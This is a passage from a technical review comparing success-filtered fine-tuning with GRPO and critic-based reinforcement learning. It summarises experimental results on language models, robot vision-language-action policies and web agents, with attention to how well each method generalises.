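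Kim and Barke study this under the name *enrichment*, meaning any outside guidance that makes successful attempts more common, such as hints, partial solutions or tree search. They prove that simple reinforcement learning on enriched attempts, without correcting for the change of sampler, pushes the policy in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the enriched successes. Both methods train the policy as if the reward of each trajectory τ were R(τ) · q(τ)/π(τ) rather than R(τ), where q(τ) and π(τ) are the probabilities of τ under the enriched sampler and the policy.

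In their example, a task has two equally correct answers. The policy gives them probabilities of 1 and 4 percent, and the enriched sampler gives them 10 and 2 percent. The effective reward is then 10 for the policy's rarer answer and 0.5 for its more common one. The rarer answer would make up 20 percent of the training data if the policy learned only from its own successes, but it makes up 83 percent with enrichment.

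This reweighting lets search move a policy beyond its usual behaviour, but it also changes what the bound guarantees. The bound now equals the true success rate at q instead of at the old policy. A policy that matches the kept data will do at least as well as the sampler did, so it is sure to improve on the old policy if the search was better than that policy. If the search was worse, training on its successes can make the policy worse too. So it would matter if Xu and colleagues' theorem held for their actual algorithm.

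A poor guide can keep a policy from learning the best outputs. In one of Kim and Barke's lookup-table experiments, strings with one opening earned a reward of 1 and strings with another earned 0.5. The guide favoured the half-reward strings, giving them an effective reward of 2.15, compared with 0.46 for the full-reward strings. The policy trained on guided attempts levelled off at a reward of 0.5, while the same policy without the guide eventually learned to produce the full-reward strings.

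Another problem arises only when the search can return to earlier states. Suppose the search opens two wrong cupboards, returns to the earlier state each time, and finds the pan in the third. The successful path goes straight to the third cupboard, and nothing in its observations explains the choice. A policy trained on such paths learns only how often each place holds a pan. It learns to keep looking after a wrong guess only if the data includes paths that contain wrong guesses.

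A developer could cancel the distortion by weighting each success by π(τ)/q(τ). This restores the policy's own expected update but also removes the extra weight on rare solutions. Each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so it can become very large for long attempts.

Kim and Barke tested enrichment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with and without a version of this correction designed to keep the weights manageable. They used 500 difficult mathematics problems on which single attempts succeeded about 2 percent of the time, and averaged the results over three training runs. Training without enrichment did better for roughly the first 250 of 500 steps, then fell behind. It also reduced the model's chance of solving held-out problems at least once in many attempts, while both enriched versions increased it. For single attempts, the corrected version's lead was too small to rule out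 chance.

The experiment suggests that new successes can keep a policy from narrowing to the few problems it already solves. But those successes came from showing a model part of the solution, which is outside knowledge that tree search lacks, and the experiment used GRPO rather than supervised fine-tuning.

### What success-only data leaves out

In 100 attempts at the pan task, the robot goes to the countertop 90 times and the cupboard 10 times. The filter keeps 45 countertop successes and 9 cupboard successes. It discards 45 countertop failures and one cupboard failure, which are the clearest evidence that the cupboard is the better choice. Nobody could tell from the kept data alone whether the 45 countertop successes took 50 attempts or 500.

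One advantage of discarding failures is that training is stable. Training that lowers the probability of failed attempts has no natural stopping point, since the log of a probability can fall without limit, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that this can ruin a model. Training only on successes avoids this problem because its objective has an upper bound.

The filter also ignores which actions within an attempt mattered. Among successful attempts that pass through state s, the share that take action a is

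π_old(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the chance of eventual success after taking a in s, and V(s) is the chance of success from s before choosing. If the robot has a 60 percent chance of success, opens an empty drawer and still has a 60 percent chance, the ratio is 1. Fine-tuning leaves the probability of that useless action where it was. This fits the household results of Xu and colleagues, where search successes raised the success rate and only the later preference training made attempts shorter.

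Keeping only successful trajectories skews the training data towards easy tasks. With 192 attempts at each task, a task the policy completes 90 percent of the time contributes about 173 successes, and one it completes 2 percent of the time contributes about 4. The supervised loss gives each success the same weight, so training concentrates on tasks the policy has nearly mastered.

### How GRPO uses the same attempts

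GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, keeps the failures. For a group of N attempts at the same task, it gives attempt i an *advantage* of

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. If N is 8 and only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.47 and each failure gets −0.35. If seven succeed, each success gets 0.35 and the failure gets −2.47. A success on the harder task, where only one attempt succeeds, therefore gets seven times the weight of a success on the easier one. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

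GRPO's strength may not come from its use of failures. Kim and Barke show that on a single task, with fresh attempts and no extra constraints, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as simple reinforcement learning that uses only successes. Across tasks the direction changes, because GRPO gives hard tasks more weight. With groups of 16, it multiplies the simple update by about 3.2 on a task the policy solves 5 percent of the time, and by 1.9 on one it solves half the time. Subtracting the group's average reward also usually makes each update less noisy. GRPO normally draws new attempts at every step, whereas success-filtered fine-tuning often makes many passes over one old batch.

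### A controlled comparison

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compares the two methods on the same problems with the same success test. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers to filter and transform in several steps, ending in a single number. In one hard example, the policy must square the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, reverse the digits of each result and find the lower of the two middle values, which is 652. A program computes every answer exactly, so the success test is very reliable.

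The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and Chaudhry trained only a small set of added weights. Eight attempts by the untrained model determined each problem's difficulty. Problems with at least six correct answers were easy, those with two to five were medium, and the rest were hard. There were three training sets:

- Easy: 100 easy problems.
- Mixed: 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
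- Curated: the 73 mixed problems with at least one success and one failure in the eight attempts.

Chaudhry trained each method on each set three times with different random seeds. For success-filtered fine-tuning, the base model made 192 attempts at each problem, and Chaudhry removed exact duplicates from the successes and trained on the rest. This took 19,200 attempts for each of the easy and mixed sets, the same number that GRPO made over 300 training steps. On the curated set, fine-tuning used 14,016 attempts and GRPO used 19,200. Fine-tuning had the advantage of a search over 27 training configurations, while GRPO used a recipe from earlier work with no tuning.

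Another version of fine-tuning ran for three rounds on the curated problems, and the second and third rounds used new attempts from the improved model. The table gives results on 300 held-out test problems, except in the last column, which covers only the first 100. "Single answer" means the model always chose its most probable next token, and "random attempts" is the average success rate when it sampled instead.

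| Training | Single answer | Random attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-tuning, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuning, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
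| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. One round of fine-tuning hardly changed the model's single answers. It raised the success rate of random attempts by 9 to 12 points, but some or all of that gain may come from tidier formatting, because a control run that rewarded the model for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised the same measure by 18 points.

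The successes kept for fine-tuning were strongly skewed towards easy tasks. Hard problems made up 34 percent of the mixed set but only 7.5 percent of the successes kept (595 of 7,961). Most of GRPO's advantage came from the hard test problems, where the untrained model scored 29.0 percent, the fine-tuned models 23.3 to 29.7 percent, and the GRPO models 40.7 to 58.0 percent.

Chaudhry had predicted that fine-tuning on a curated set of intermediate-difficulty problems would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but it scored 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning on the mixed set. That difference is close to the 2.3 points by which results could shift between computers, so curation probably neither helped nor hurt much. Even within the curated set, problems the model solved more often still contributed more successes to the training data.

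Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30 percent of the gap. This estimate is also shaky, because the three-round version trained for more steps and on more successes as well as on fresher ones. The remaining 70 percent combines the effects of GRPO resampling 300 times instead of three, learning from failures, giving more weight to hard problems, using a larger learning rate and making more attempts.

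Other work suggests that frequent resampling matters a great deal. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which Chaudhry cites, found that training only on successes performed nearly as well as GRPO when every iteration used new attempts from the current policy. That study drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry used at most 100. The two results are compatible, and together they are stronger evidence against training on a single batch of successes than against success-only training in general.

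On this task, all the trained models had roughly the same coverage (the share of problems solved within 64 attempts) as the untrained one. The small declines in the table are within the uncertainty of a 100-problem sample. GRPO did make the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

GRPO's answers were longer than fine-tuning's, and any answer that reached a length limit counted as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points on the test set if every cut-off answer from fine-tuning were counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong. On a separate set of longer problems, 20 to 55 percent of GRPO's answers hit the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. Chaudhry planned the main comparison on the curated set in advance, but added the easy and mixed comparisons and the three-round version after seeing the test results.

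Chaudhry's experiment is careful, but it covers only one small model and one artificial kind of problem. The task also takes a single turn, so the model receives no observations while it writes its answer. An agent in a kitchen or on a website can enter states its demonstrations never covered, and training on its own successes may teach it how to act there. That benefit can't appear in a single-turn task, so the result may understate what success-filtered fine-tuning does for agents.

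### Better ways to select training data

Developers can keep the supervised loss but change which actions it covers. They can use parts of failed attempts. If a robot finds the pan, washes it and then drops it, it has done most of the task correctly, but a filter that keeps only successes discards the whole attempt. A developer who knows where the attempt went wrong can train on the actions before that point. Developers can also keep the mistake in the record, leave it out of the loss, and train on the actions that recover from it. The policy then learns what to do after the mistake without learning to make it. Gao and colleagues used a similar idea when they built spliced recoveries from search trees.

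Partial credit is simpler, since it needs only a graded score. Qin and Springenberg count a trajectory once for every quality threshold it passes, so better attempts appear more often in the data. In simulated walking and hopping tasks with recordings of mixed quality, this raised scores by 4 to 7 points over a plain filter. With expert recordings it made almost no difference, probably because the recordings varied little in quality.

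Partial credit can also slow a policy's improvement. Suppose that 80 percent of attempts complete half the task and earn 0.5, 5 percent complete all of it and earn 1, and the rest earn nothing. Under the update rule, the half-finished attempts rise to 89 percent of the new policy's behaviour and the complete ones to only 11 percent. A strict filter would train on complete attempts alone. It therefore seems best to give partial credit only until a task has a full success.

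A developer can deal with the useless drawer by rejecting single steps, keeping only the actions in a successful attempt that raise the estimated chance of success. Good estimates are hard to get. Telling an action with a 60 percent chance of success from one with 50 percent would take around 200 continuations from each. A search with three simulations can't make such fine distinctions, although it can spot an action that ruins the task. Some robot systems train a critic to supply the estimates instead. Putta and colleagues got a small gain from comparing single actions instead of whole attempts, which is modest evidence that step-level selection helps.

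Selecting for variety changes the balance between routes or between tasks. If a developer kept equal numbers of countertop and cupboard successes, the robot would use each route half the time and succeed in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 57 percent under the ordinary rule. Equal numbers help only because the rarer route is the better one. If the cupboard route succeeded just 10 percent of the time, the same policy would fall from 46 to 30 percent, because keeping equal numbers discards the information about how often each route failed. Where a route either always works or never does, selecting for variety does not lower success on the task.

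Variety also depends on how a different route is defined. Chaudhry removed only exact duplicates, so two solutions with the same reasoning both stayed in the data if they differed by one word. Limiting the number of successes per problem would reduce the skew towards easy tasks. Chaudhry suggests that this might narrow the gap with GRPO, but didn't test it.

Some methods that tighten the lower bound tend to reduce variety. Zhu and colleagues analyse *dynamic fine-tuning*, which weights each training example by the probability the policy already gives it, and show that this concentrates training on a shrinking part of the data. With 10,000 expert examples, the method raised a model's average score in mathematics to 27.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, it reduced another model's score from 31.4 to 29.2 percent. Adding a penalty for moving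 away from the original model raised the medical score to 42.0 percent and kept the gain in mathematics. The training examples were demonstrations rather than self-generated successes, but the same weighting would favour the countertop over the cupboard as long as the robot used the countertop more.

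## Evidence from robots and simulated households

Researchers can plot a robot arm's path, so they can check fairly directly whether a trained policy moves in ways that don't appear in its demonstrations. Most of the policies below are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Developers first train them on large collections of recorded robot movements, then often fine-tune them to imitate a few demonstrations of the target tasks.

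### Movements that no demonstration contained

The best-known example comes from *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), where one simulated task is to move a can next to a pot. In the demonstrations, the arm grasps the can, lifts it and sets it down by the pot. During further training, the policy learned to push the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut". The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, as the survey *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025) notes, so it did not favour grasping over pushing.

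However, pushcut emerged from reinforcement learning (GRPO), not success-filtered fine-tuning. Success-filtered fine-tuning could also reinforce pushing once the policy had pushed the can into place by accident, because it trains on successful trajectories regardless of how they succeeded, but Li and colleagues' observation doesn't test that.

In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked more deliberately for new movements. They trained a policy to imitate one demonstration of each task in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They then trained it further with a variant of GRPO that gives a failed attempt partial reward if it resembles the successful attempts in the same batch. Average success over 40 tasks rose from 48.9 to 99.2 percent. In plots for three of the tasks, the gripper approaches objects along paths unlike the one demonstrated and grips them in different places.

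Fei and colleagues also compared this kind of training with cloning the full set of demonstrations. In ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the policy trained by reinforcement learning moved through more of the workspace, including areas the cloned policy never reached. They don't measure this spread numerically, and a policy that moved aimlessly would also cover more space. Their results are more informative on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and four other features of the same tasks. The policy that started from one demonstration per task completed 59.6 percent of these altered tasks, up from 19.4 percent before practice. The policy cloned from the full set completed 51.1 percent.

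So reinforcement learning can produce new routes and more success in altered scenes. However, Fei and colleagues' method learns from failures as well as successes, so it doesn't directly test fine-tuning on successes alone. Also, a grasp missing from one demonstration may still have occurred in the robot data the model trained on earlier.

### Who produces the successes

Robots have been trained on their own practice since at least 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced RoboCat. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey by Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), cites RoboCat as a system that updates its policy from robot experience. For a new task, people supplied between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. A copy of the policy trained on them and practised the task, and researchers added its recorded practice to the training data for the next general version. Because people demonstrated every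 new task, RoboCat is mainly evidence about how reliably a policy performs tasks it has been shown.

In *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their policy separately on demonstrated, practised and held-out tasks. Their method, iRe-VLA, starts by cloning demonstrations and then alternates between two stages. In the first, the large vision-language part of the model stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains a small action head on one new task. In the second, the whole model trains by imitation on the successes from that practice and the original demonstrations. The second stage is success-filtered fine-tuning, but the successes come from a policy that reinforcement learning has already improved.

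People had provided 50 demonstration trajectories for each of 25 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks. The practised and held-out tasks used objects with new shapes, colours and positions. Guo and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO runs also replayed the demonstrations after each task.

| Meta-World tasks | Cloned policy | PPO with replay | iRe-VLA |
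|---|---|---|---|
| 25 demonstrated tasks | 83% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 practised tasks (average) | 41% | 35% | 89% |
| 10 held-out tasks | 51% | 39% | 80% |

The 29-point gain on held-out tasks is evidence that the policy can succeed with new objects. A real robot arm showed the same pattern. Its picking demonstrations covered only blocks in four colours, and it practised on objects such as eggplants and carrots for about an hour each. Its success rate rose from 35 to 80 percent on the practised objects, and from 37 to 61 percent on objects it had neither seen demonstrated nor practised on.

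Guo and colleagues don't test a policy that skips the reinforcement learning stage and trains only on the cloned policy's own successes, so their results can't show how much the imitation stage would achieve alone. Keeping the vision-language part fixed in both stages lowered performance, so it matters which weights the imitation stage changes. The researchers also say that the method improves skills of types the policy has already seen but can't teach it entirely new ones. This leaves open whether a policy can learn through practice to solve tasks on which the base policy always fails.

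*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate *residual policy*, which adds a correction to each action that the base policy proposes. Once the residual policy has learned corrections that lead to success, the successful trajectories that the two policies produce together become fine-tuning data for the base policy. The residual policy serves the same purpose as tree search in MCTS-EP. The stated aim is a higher success rate on manipulation tasks with a 0-or-1 reward, which is more about reliability than about solving tasks the base policy has never solved.

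### A direct test with up to 144 tasks

None of these experiments isolates the effect of success-filtered fine-tuning. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) does not isolate it either. It found that reinforcement learning generalised better than cloning to unfamiliar tables, textures, objects and instruction wordings, but the cloned policy was trained on expert demonstrations rather than its own successes.

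The closest direct test is Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026). It examines whether practice on some tasks improves a policy on others, and compares three methods, including success-filtered fine-tuning.

The base policy is π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model from the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert turns the result into movements. The policy predicts 15 actions at a time, carries out the first five and then predicts again from new images.

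Every task in the main experiment is to grasp and lift a named object in a simulated home. The benchmark, MolmoSpaces, has 18 kinds of object, each in 55 or 56 scenes. Korniak and colleagues built training sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 144 tasks, where a task is one object in one scene. The set of 144 has 12 kinds of object in 12 scenes each, the set of 64 has eight in eight, and the smaller sets follow the same pattern. They chose the tasks so that the base policy would succeed about 30 percent of the time on every set, which makes the larger sets more varied but not harder on average.

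Training usually lasted ten rounds. In each round the policy made 20 attempts at every task, and then the learning method updated. The final test used 32 attempts per task, and each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. The three methods were:

- *Success-filtered fine-tuning.* The policy trains to imitate its successful attempts, and all its weights can change.
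- *Best-of-N.* The policy doesn't change at all. A critic learns from every attempt, including failures, to predict how soon the robot will succeed after a given movement. At each decision the policy proposes 32 movements and the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted value.
- *Critic-guided training.* A method called OGPO trains the action expert to produce movements that the critic rates highly. It also imitates successful attempts, which keeps training stable. In the final test, the policy acts without the critic's help.

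#### Practised tasks

OGPO, best-of-N and success-filtered fine-tuning all improved on the base policy. On sets of several tasks, OGPO scored 43 to 50 points higher than success-filtered fine-tuning, and best-of-N scored 15 to 21 points higher. When the policy practised only one task, OGPO led success-filtered fine-tuning by 53 points and best-of-N led it by 26.

One likely reason is that the critic also learns from failures, which make up about 14 of every 20 attempts when the success rate is 30 percent.

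#### Familiar objects in new scenes

Korniak and colleagues tested each policy on its training objects in eight new scenes per object. The critic-based methods beat the base policy by up to 58 percentage points, which would raise the success rate from about 30 to nearly 90 percent.

Success-filtered fine-tuning also generalised in a separate experiment, where the policy practised picking up a box in up to 16 scenes. Success in eight new scenes rose by 31 points with success-filtered fine-tuning and by 36.5 with best-of-N. This is good evidence that a policy can apply what it learns from its own successes in rooms where it has never practised. The unseen rooms in ALFWorld test the same kind of change, although a text agent doesn't have to cope with a different view of the room.

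#### New objects

Six kinds of object appeared in no training set: atomisers, bowls, forks, knives, remote controls and wine bottles. The base policy picked them up 29 percent of the time. The critic-based methods raised that rate by up to 39 points. Success-filtered fine-tuning on 64 tasks lowered it by 10.6 points, so practice on eight kinds of object made the policy worse at handling others.

Success-filtered fine-tuning improved the policy's handling of bowls, but on the other new objects, Korniak and colleagues saw substantial improvement only in methods that used a critic.

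Success-filtered fine-tuning may have done worse on new objects because it changed too many weights. It trained the whole model, while OGPO trained only the action expert. When Korniak and colleagues trained only the action expert with the filtered method on the 64-task set, its drop on new objects shrank from 10.6 to 2.2 points, but it barely improved on the base policy even on practised tasks. The choice of weights therefore explains much of the drop, but not why OGPO gained so much on new objects while the filtered method failed to gain.

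Training time doesn't seem to explain the difference either. On the 144-task set, the critic-based methods ran for 15 rounds and success-filtered fine-tuning ran for 10. But the filtered method stopped improving early and then declined slightly, so five more rounds probably wouldn't have helped.

A third, untested explanation is that Korniak and colleagues trained the filtered policy only on practice attempts, whereas Guo and colleagues mixed the original demonstrations into every imitation stage to prevent forgetting. Mixing in the older demonstrations might have prevented most of the 10.6-point loss. It is less clear that this would have produced a gain, since the base policy had already trained on everything those demonstrations show about grasping a fork.

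#### Forgetting, and the value of variety

With a single practice task, every method made the policy worse on new objects and at best modestly better in new scenes. As the number of tasks grew, the critic-based methods stopped making the policy forget and began to help it generalise.

The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. Korniak and colleagues compared practice on one object in many scenes with practice on many objects in one scene each. With OGPO, practising on one object in even 16 scenes hardly raised success on new objects above the base policy's, while practising on eight objects raised success both on new objects and in new scenes. With best-of-N, the policy that practised in eight scenes did 6.6 points better in new scenes than the policy that practised on eight objects, but 9.4 points worse on new objects.

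Their explanation is that a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object often requires a different grasp. By this reasoning, a thousand successful pan deliveries in different kitchens should help the robot deliver a pan in a new kitchen but do little for a task that needs different actions.

#### Why a critic might transfer better

Korniak and colleagues argue that what a critic learns about one object carries over to others of similar shape. In one comparison, they trained on either a box or a spatula and tested on a knife. Training on the spatula, the more similar shape, worked better with a critic, but similarity made no consistent difference with success-filtered fine-tuning.

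Results from the larger training sets support the same conclusion. Going from 64 to 144 tasks added soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, which are roughly bottle-shaped. Best-of-N's success rate then rose from 24 to 44 percent on wine bottles and from 29 to 42 percent on atomisers. Success with forks and knives stopped rising at 64 tasks, possibly because the new objects didn't resemble them.

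Wine bottles also show that changing the policy can make it worse. OGPO reached only 12 percent on them after 144 tasks, well below the base policy, while best-of-N reached 44 percent with the policy frozen. The frozen policy could evidently produce workable grasps for a bottle, and further training had made those grasps rarer.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critic from the effect of the failures it learns from. A critic trained only on successes might transfer no better than the filtered policy did. Some evidence suggests, however, that imitation itself isn't the obstacle. Korniak and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those the critic rates above average. It generally did better than adding a best-of-N critic to a filtered policy. This suggests that success-filtered fine-tuning is weak at least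 partly because it treats every action in a successful attempt as equally worth copying.

#### How far the result reaches

The main experiment covers only one motion, picking things up, and only in simulation. The tasks in LIBERO differ from each other much more. After practice on up to 64 of them, the policy trained with success-filtered fine-tuning got substantially worse at 25 unseen tasks, and best-of-N got very slightly worse. Korniak and colleagues didn't run OGPO on this test. Critics therefore help generalisation between related tasks, but there is no evidence here that they help with unrelated ones.

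Forks and wine bottles were "unseen" in the sense that they were missing from the policy's practice, but they may well have appeared in the demonstrations that π0.5 originally learned from. The base policy already picked up the new objects 29 percent of the time. The experiment therefore measures how far the benefits of practice spread, and doesn't establish that the policy went beyond everything its experts had shown it. Korniak and colleagues also needed tasks on which the base policy sometimes succeeded, so their results provide little evidence about tasks it had never solved.

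Even so, this is strong evidence against a simple version of Xu and colleagues' claim. Training a policy on its own successes does generalise to new surroundings, but it made the policy worse in the one large experiment that tested new objects.

### Successes the policy couldn't reach alone

Korniak and colleagues trained their filtered policy only on successes it could already produce. The argument for MCTS-EP is that tree search adds successes the policy could not produce alone. No robot experiment tests this with tree search, but *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a close equivalent that uses a language model instead.

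Tao and colleagues studied 18 multi-step household tasks, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the stove. Their policy often finished one step and then stalled. During data collection, an off-the-shelf vision-language model monitored the robot and replaced the full instruction with the next step, chosen from a prepared list. The policy still produced every movement. When an attempt succeeded, they restored the original instruction in the record, so that fine-tuning would teach the policy to complete the whole task without step-by-step instructions.

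They then fine-tuned several copies of the policy in the same way. The same human demonstrations made up 80 percent of each copy's training data. The remaining 20 percent was split equally among the tasks, and only its source differed between copies. Each policy made 1,080 attempts, without a coach, in kitchens where it had never practised.

| Source of the remaining 20 percent | Success in new kitchens |
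|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.4% |
| Human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes | 51.9% |
| Coached successes, coach sees only camera images | 56.8% |
| Coached successes, coach reads a description of the scene | 59.3% |

The policy's own successes were slightly more useful than extra human demonstrations, and a second training run supports this. Over both runs, the better coached policy beat the policy trained on demonstrations by 10.0 points and the one trained on the policy's own successes by 5.5, which puts the policy's own successes 4.5 points ahead of demonstrations. But the policy had probably trained on many of those demonstrations before, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

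The coached successes were clearly better than either, although there were only 694 of them, compared with 794 uncoached ones. About a third of the coached successes began in situations where the policy had failed on its own. The tasks where coaching added the most new scenes tended to gain the most from fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.70 across the 18 tasks.

This is the best available evidence that new successes are more useful than familiar ones. Xu and colleagues' claim still needs a fully controlled experiment, because the coached attempts may have differed in other ways, such as wasting less time between steps. The source of the novelty also matters, because the coach knew the order of the steps, while a tree search guided only by the policy and a success test lacks that information.

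A stalled policy was 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task within 320 steps when a coach that always gave the right instruction told it what to do, an increase of 10.5 percentage points. Those figures imply that the success rate rose from about 3 to about 13 percent, so most stalled robots stayed stalled even with the right instruction. Tao and colleagues' conclusion that the policy already had the skills and only needed to be told the next step therefore seems too strong.

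*HarnessPAI* relies on much more outside help, because its fine-tuning data come from a program that directs the policy. The team tested π0.5 on LIBERO tasks in which two objects had swapped places or the instruction had changed. Fine-tuning on the program's successes raised the success rate from 34.9 to 73.7 percent. A version of π0.5 that had never trained on LIBERO improved from almost zero to 53.3 percent.

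These are the largest gains in altered scenes among the fine-tuning results here, but training and testing used the same 60 tasks, with 40 layouts of each for training and ten others for testing. The team also used the test results to choose the best point in training, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. When they trained separate policies on three groups of tasks, the gains varied widely. Success rose from 21.5 to 88.0 percent on tasks with different objects, but only from 32.5 to 54.5 percent on tasks with different goals.

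### How much of the gain needs new weights

An agent could keep its successful trajectories and look at the relevant ones before it acts, instead of fine-tuning on them. If this worked as well, much of the benefit would come from having the successes available, however the agent uses them.

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested an agent that reused its own successful trajectories in the text version of ALFWorld. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, and started with 18 trajectories from people. At each decision, it retrieved the six most similar examples and placed them in its prompt. Each time it completed a training task, it added that trajectory to its collection, but the model's weights never changed.

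Success on the test tasks rose from 73 to 84 percent after the first 100 training tasks, and to 89 percent after 3,500. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 88 percent with only the original 18 examples. The same method raised success from 55 to 64 percent in Wordcraft, a game about combining elements to make new ones, and from 75 to 79 percent on a set of database queries.

Sarukkai and colleagues then tried to pick better examples. They ran five collections of trajectories in parallel, regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best, and favoured trajectories whose retrieval had often been followed by success. This brought the success rate on ALFWorld to 93 percent. Some successful trajectories were still bad examples, because they contained poor decisions that did no harm in the original attempt but led to failure when the agent copied them elsewhere.

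Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the trajectories from the best collection in each environment.

| Environment | Gain from examples in the prompt | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 points | 23 points |
| Wordcraft | 14 points | 19 points |
| Database queries | 7 points | 4 points |

In ALFWorld, the agent gained 20 of the 23 points without any change to its weights. So a policy that improves after fine-tuning on its own successes, as one did by 34 points in Xu and colleagues' visual version of the household, hasn't necessarily gained a new ability from the training. Some of the improvement might have appeared if the developers had just shown it the same trajectories.

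The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting is limited because the agent collected the fine-tuning trajectories with good examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning benefited from the prompting method. GPT-4o-mini is also a general model that uses examples well, whereas a small policy trained only to imitate robot movements might get nothing from a trajectory in its prompt and need fine-tuning to benefit.

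*AdaRSI* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates the gains from using a vision-language-action model (VLA) better from the gains from training it further. A coding agent first improves the procedure for using the VLA, for example by giving it clearer instructions or moving the robot to a better starting position. If a step still fails, the agent collects successful demonstrations of it and trains a specialist copy of the VLA. On 16 multi-step kitchen tasks that were missing from the VLA's training data, success rose from 4.6 to 9.9 percent with better procedures, and to 13.3 percent with the specialist added.

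The procedure also changed between those last two figures, so Wang and colleagues ran a further check on five of the tasks. The earlier procedure completed 70 of 250 attempts. The final procedure completed 82 with the original weights and 95 with the specialist's, so the new weights accounted for 13 of the 25 extra successes. Their effect depended heavily on the task. The specialist nearly doubled the successes in sorting bottles for recycling, from 14 to 27 out of 50, but lowered those in washing fruit from 22 to 16. Training a specialist for every step used nearly three times as many demonstrations and did worse overall, at 11.1 percent.

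Best-of-N also improved a frozen policy in Korniak and colleagues' experiment, although it required training a critic. Choosing among 32 proposals made each decision take about 3.5 times as long, which matters more on a real robot than in simulation. A fine-tuned policy needs neither a critic nor a collection of examples when it acts.

A fine-tuned policy can also outperform the coached policy that produced its training data. When Tao and colleagues left the image-only coach switched on during the test, the policy's success rate fell from 47.4 to 41.9 percent. The coach rescued 28.7 percent of the attempts that the policy failed alone, or about 15 in every 100 attempts overall, but it must have made the policy fail about 21 others that it would have completed alone. Fine-tuning on the coached successes gave 56.8 percent, because the success filter had discarded the attempts that the coach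 spoiled.

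## Evidence from web agents

In the robot experiments, practice carried over to new rooms more readily than to new objects. Similarly, practice on a website can make a web agent better at new requests there without helping it on sites it has never visited.

### What counts as new on the web

Suppose an agent has practised finding recipes on Allrecipes. A request for a different recipe there is a new instruction on a known site. Food Network is a new site of a known kind, with a similar search box and ratings in different places. GitLab, where programmers store code and report bugs, is a new kind of site, and practising with recipes won't teach an agent how to report a bug.

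New instructions on a known site are the easiest case, because the policy can memorise the layout. A web agent usually reads a page as a text outline of its links, buttons and text boxes, or as a screenshot with these elements numbered. It acts by giving an element's number, for example to click on element 12. The same box often keeps the same number across a site's pages, so a policy can learn that searches go into box 1 and that past orders are under the third menu, without learning to recognise a search box. These habits help with new instructions on the same site but not elsewhere.

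A benchmark's design can make memorising more effective. Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks* (2024) that the 812 tasks in WebArena come from only 241 templates. In one template, the task is to find the driving time between two places, and only the place names change. A policy that has memorised the steps on the map site can complete every task from that template.

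Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* that a policy trained to imitate demonstrations on commercial websites did poorly on the WebArena sites. They suspect that it had learned habits specific to the commercial sites. For example, Google Maps can handle a search such as "pittsburgh to new york", but the OpenStreetMap site in WebArena returns nothing for it.

The WebShop and OpenTable experiments by Xu et al. and Putta et al. tested each policy on the site where it had practised, so their results are evidence only about generalisation to new instructions.

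### New instructions on known sites

Patel and colleagues ran an early test of self-training on WebArena. Their model, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, attempted every task and completed 58. To choose the training data, they discarded attempts in which the model declared the task impossible, gave no answer or caused an error, but did not test whether the remaining attempts had succeeded. This left 58 attempts, of which only about 25 had succeeded.

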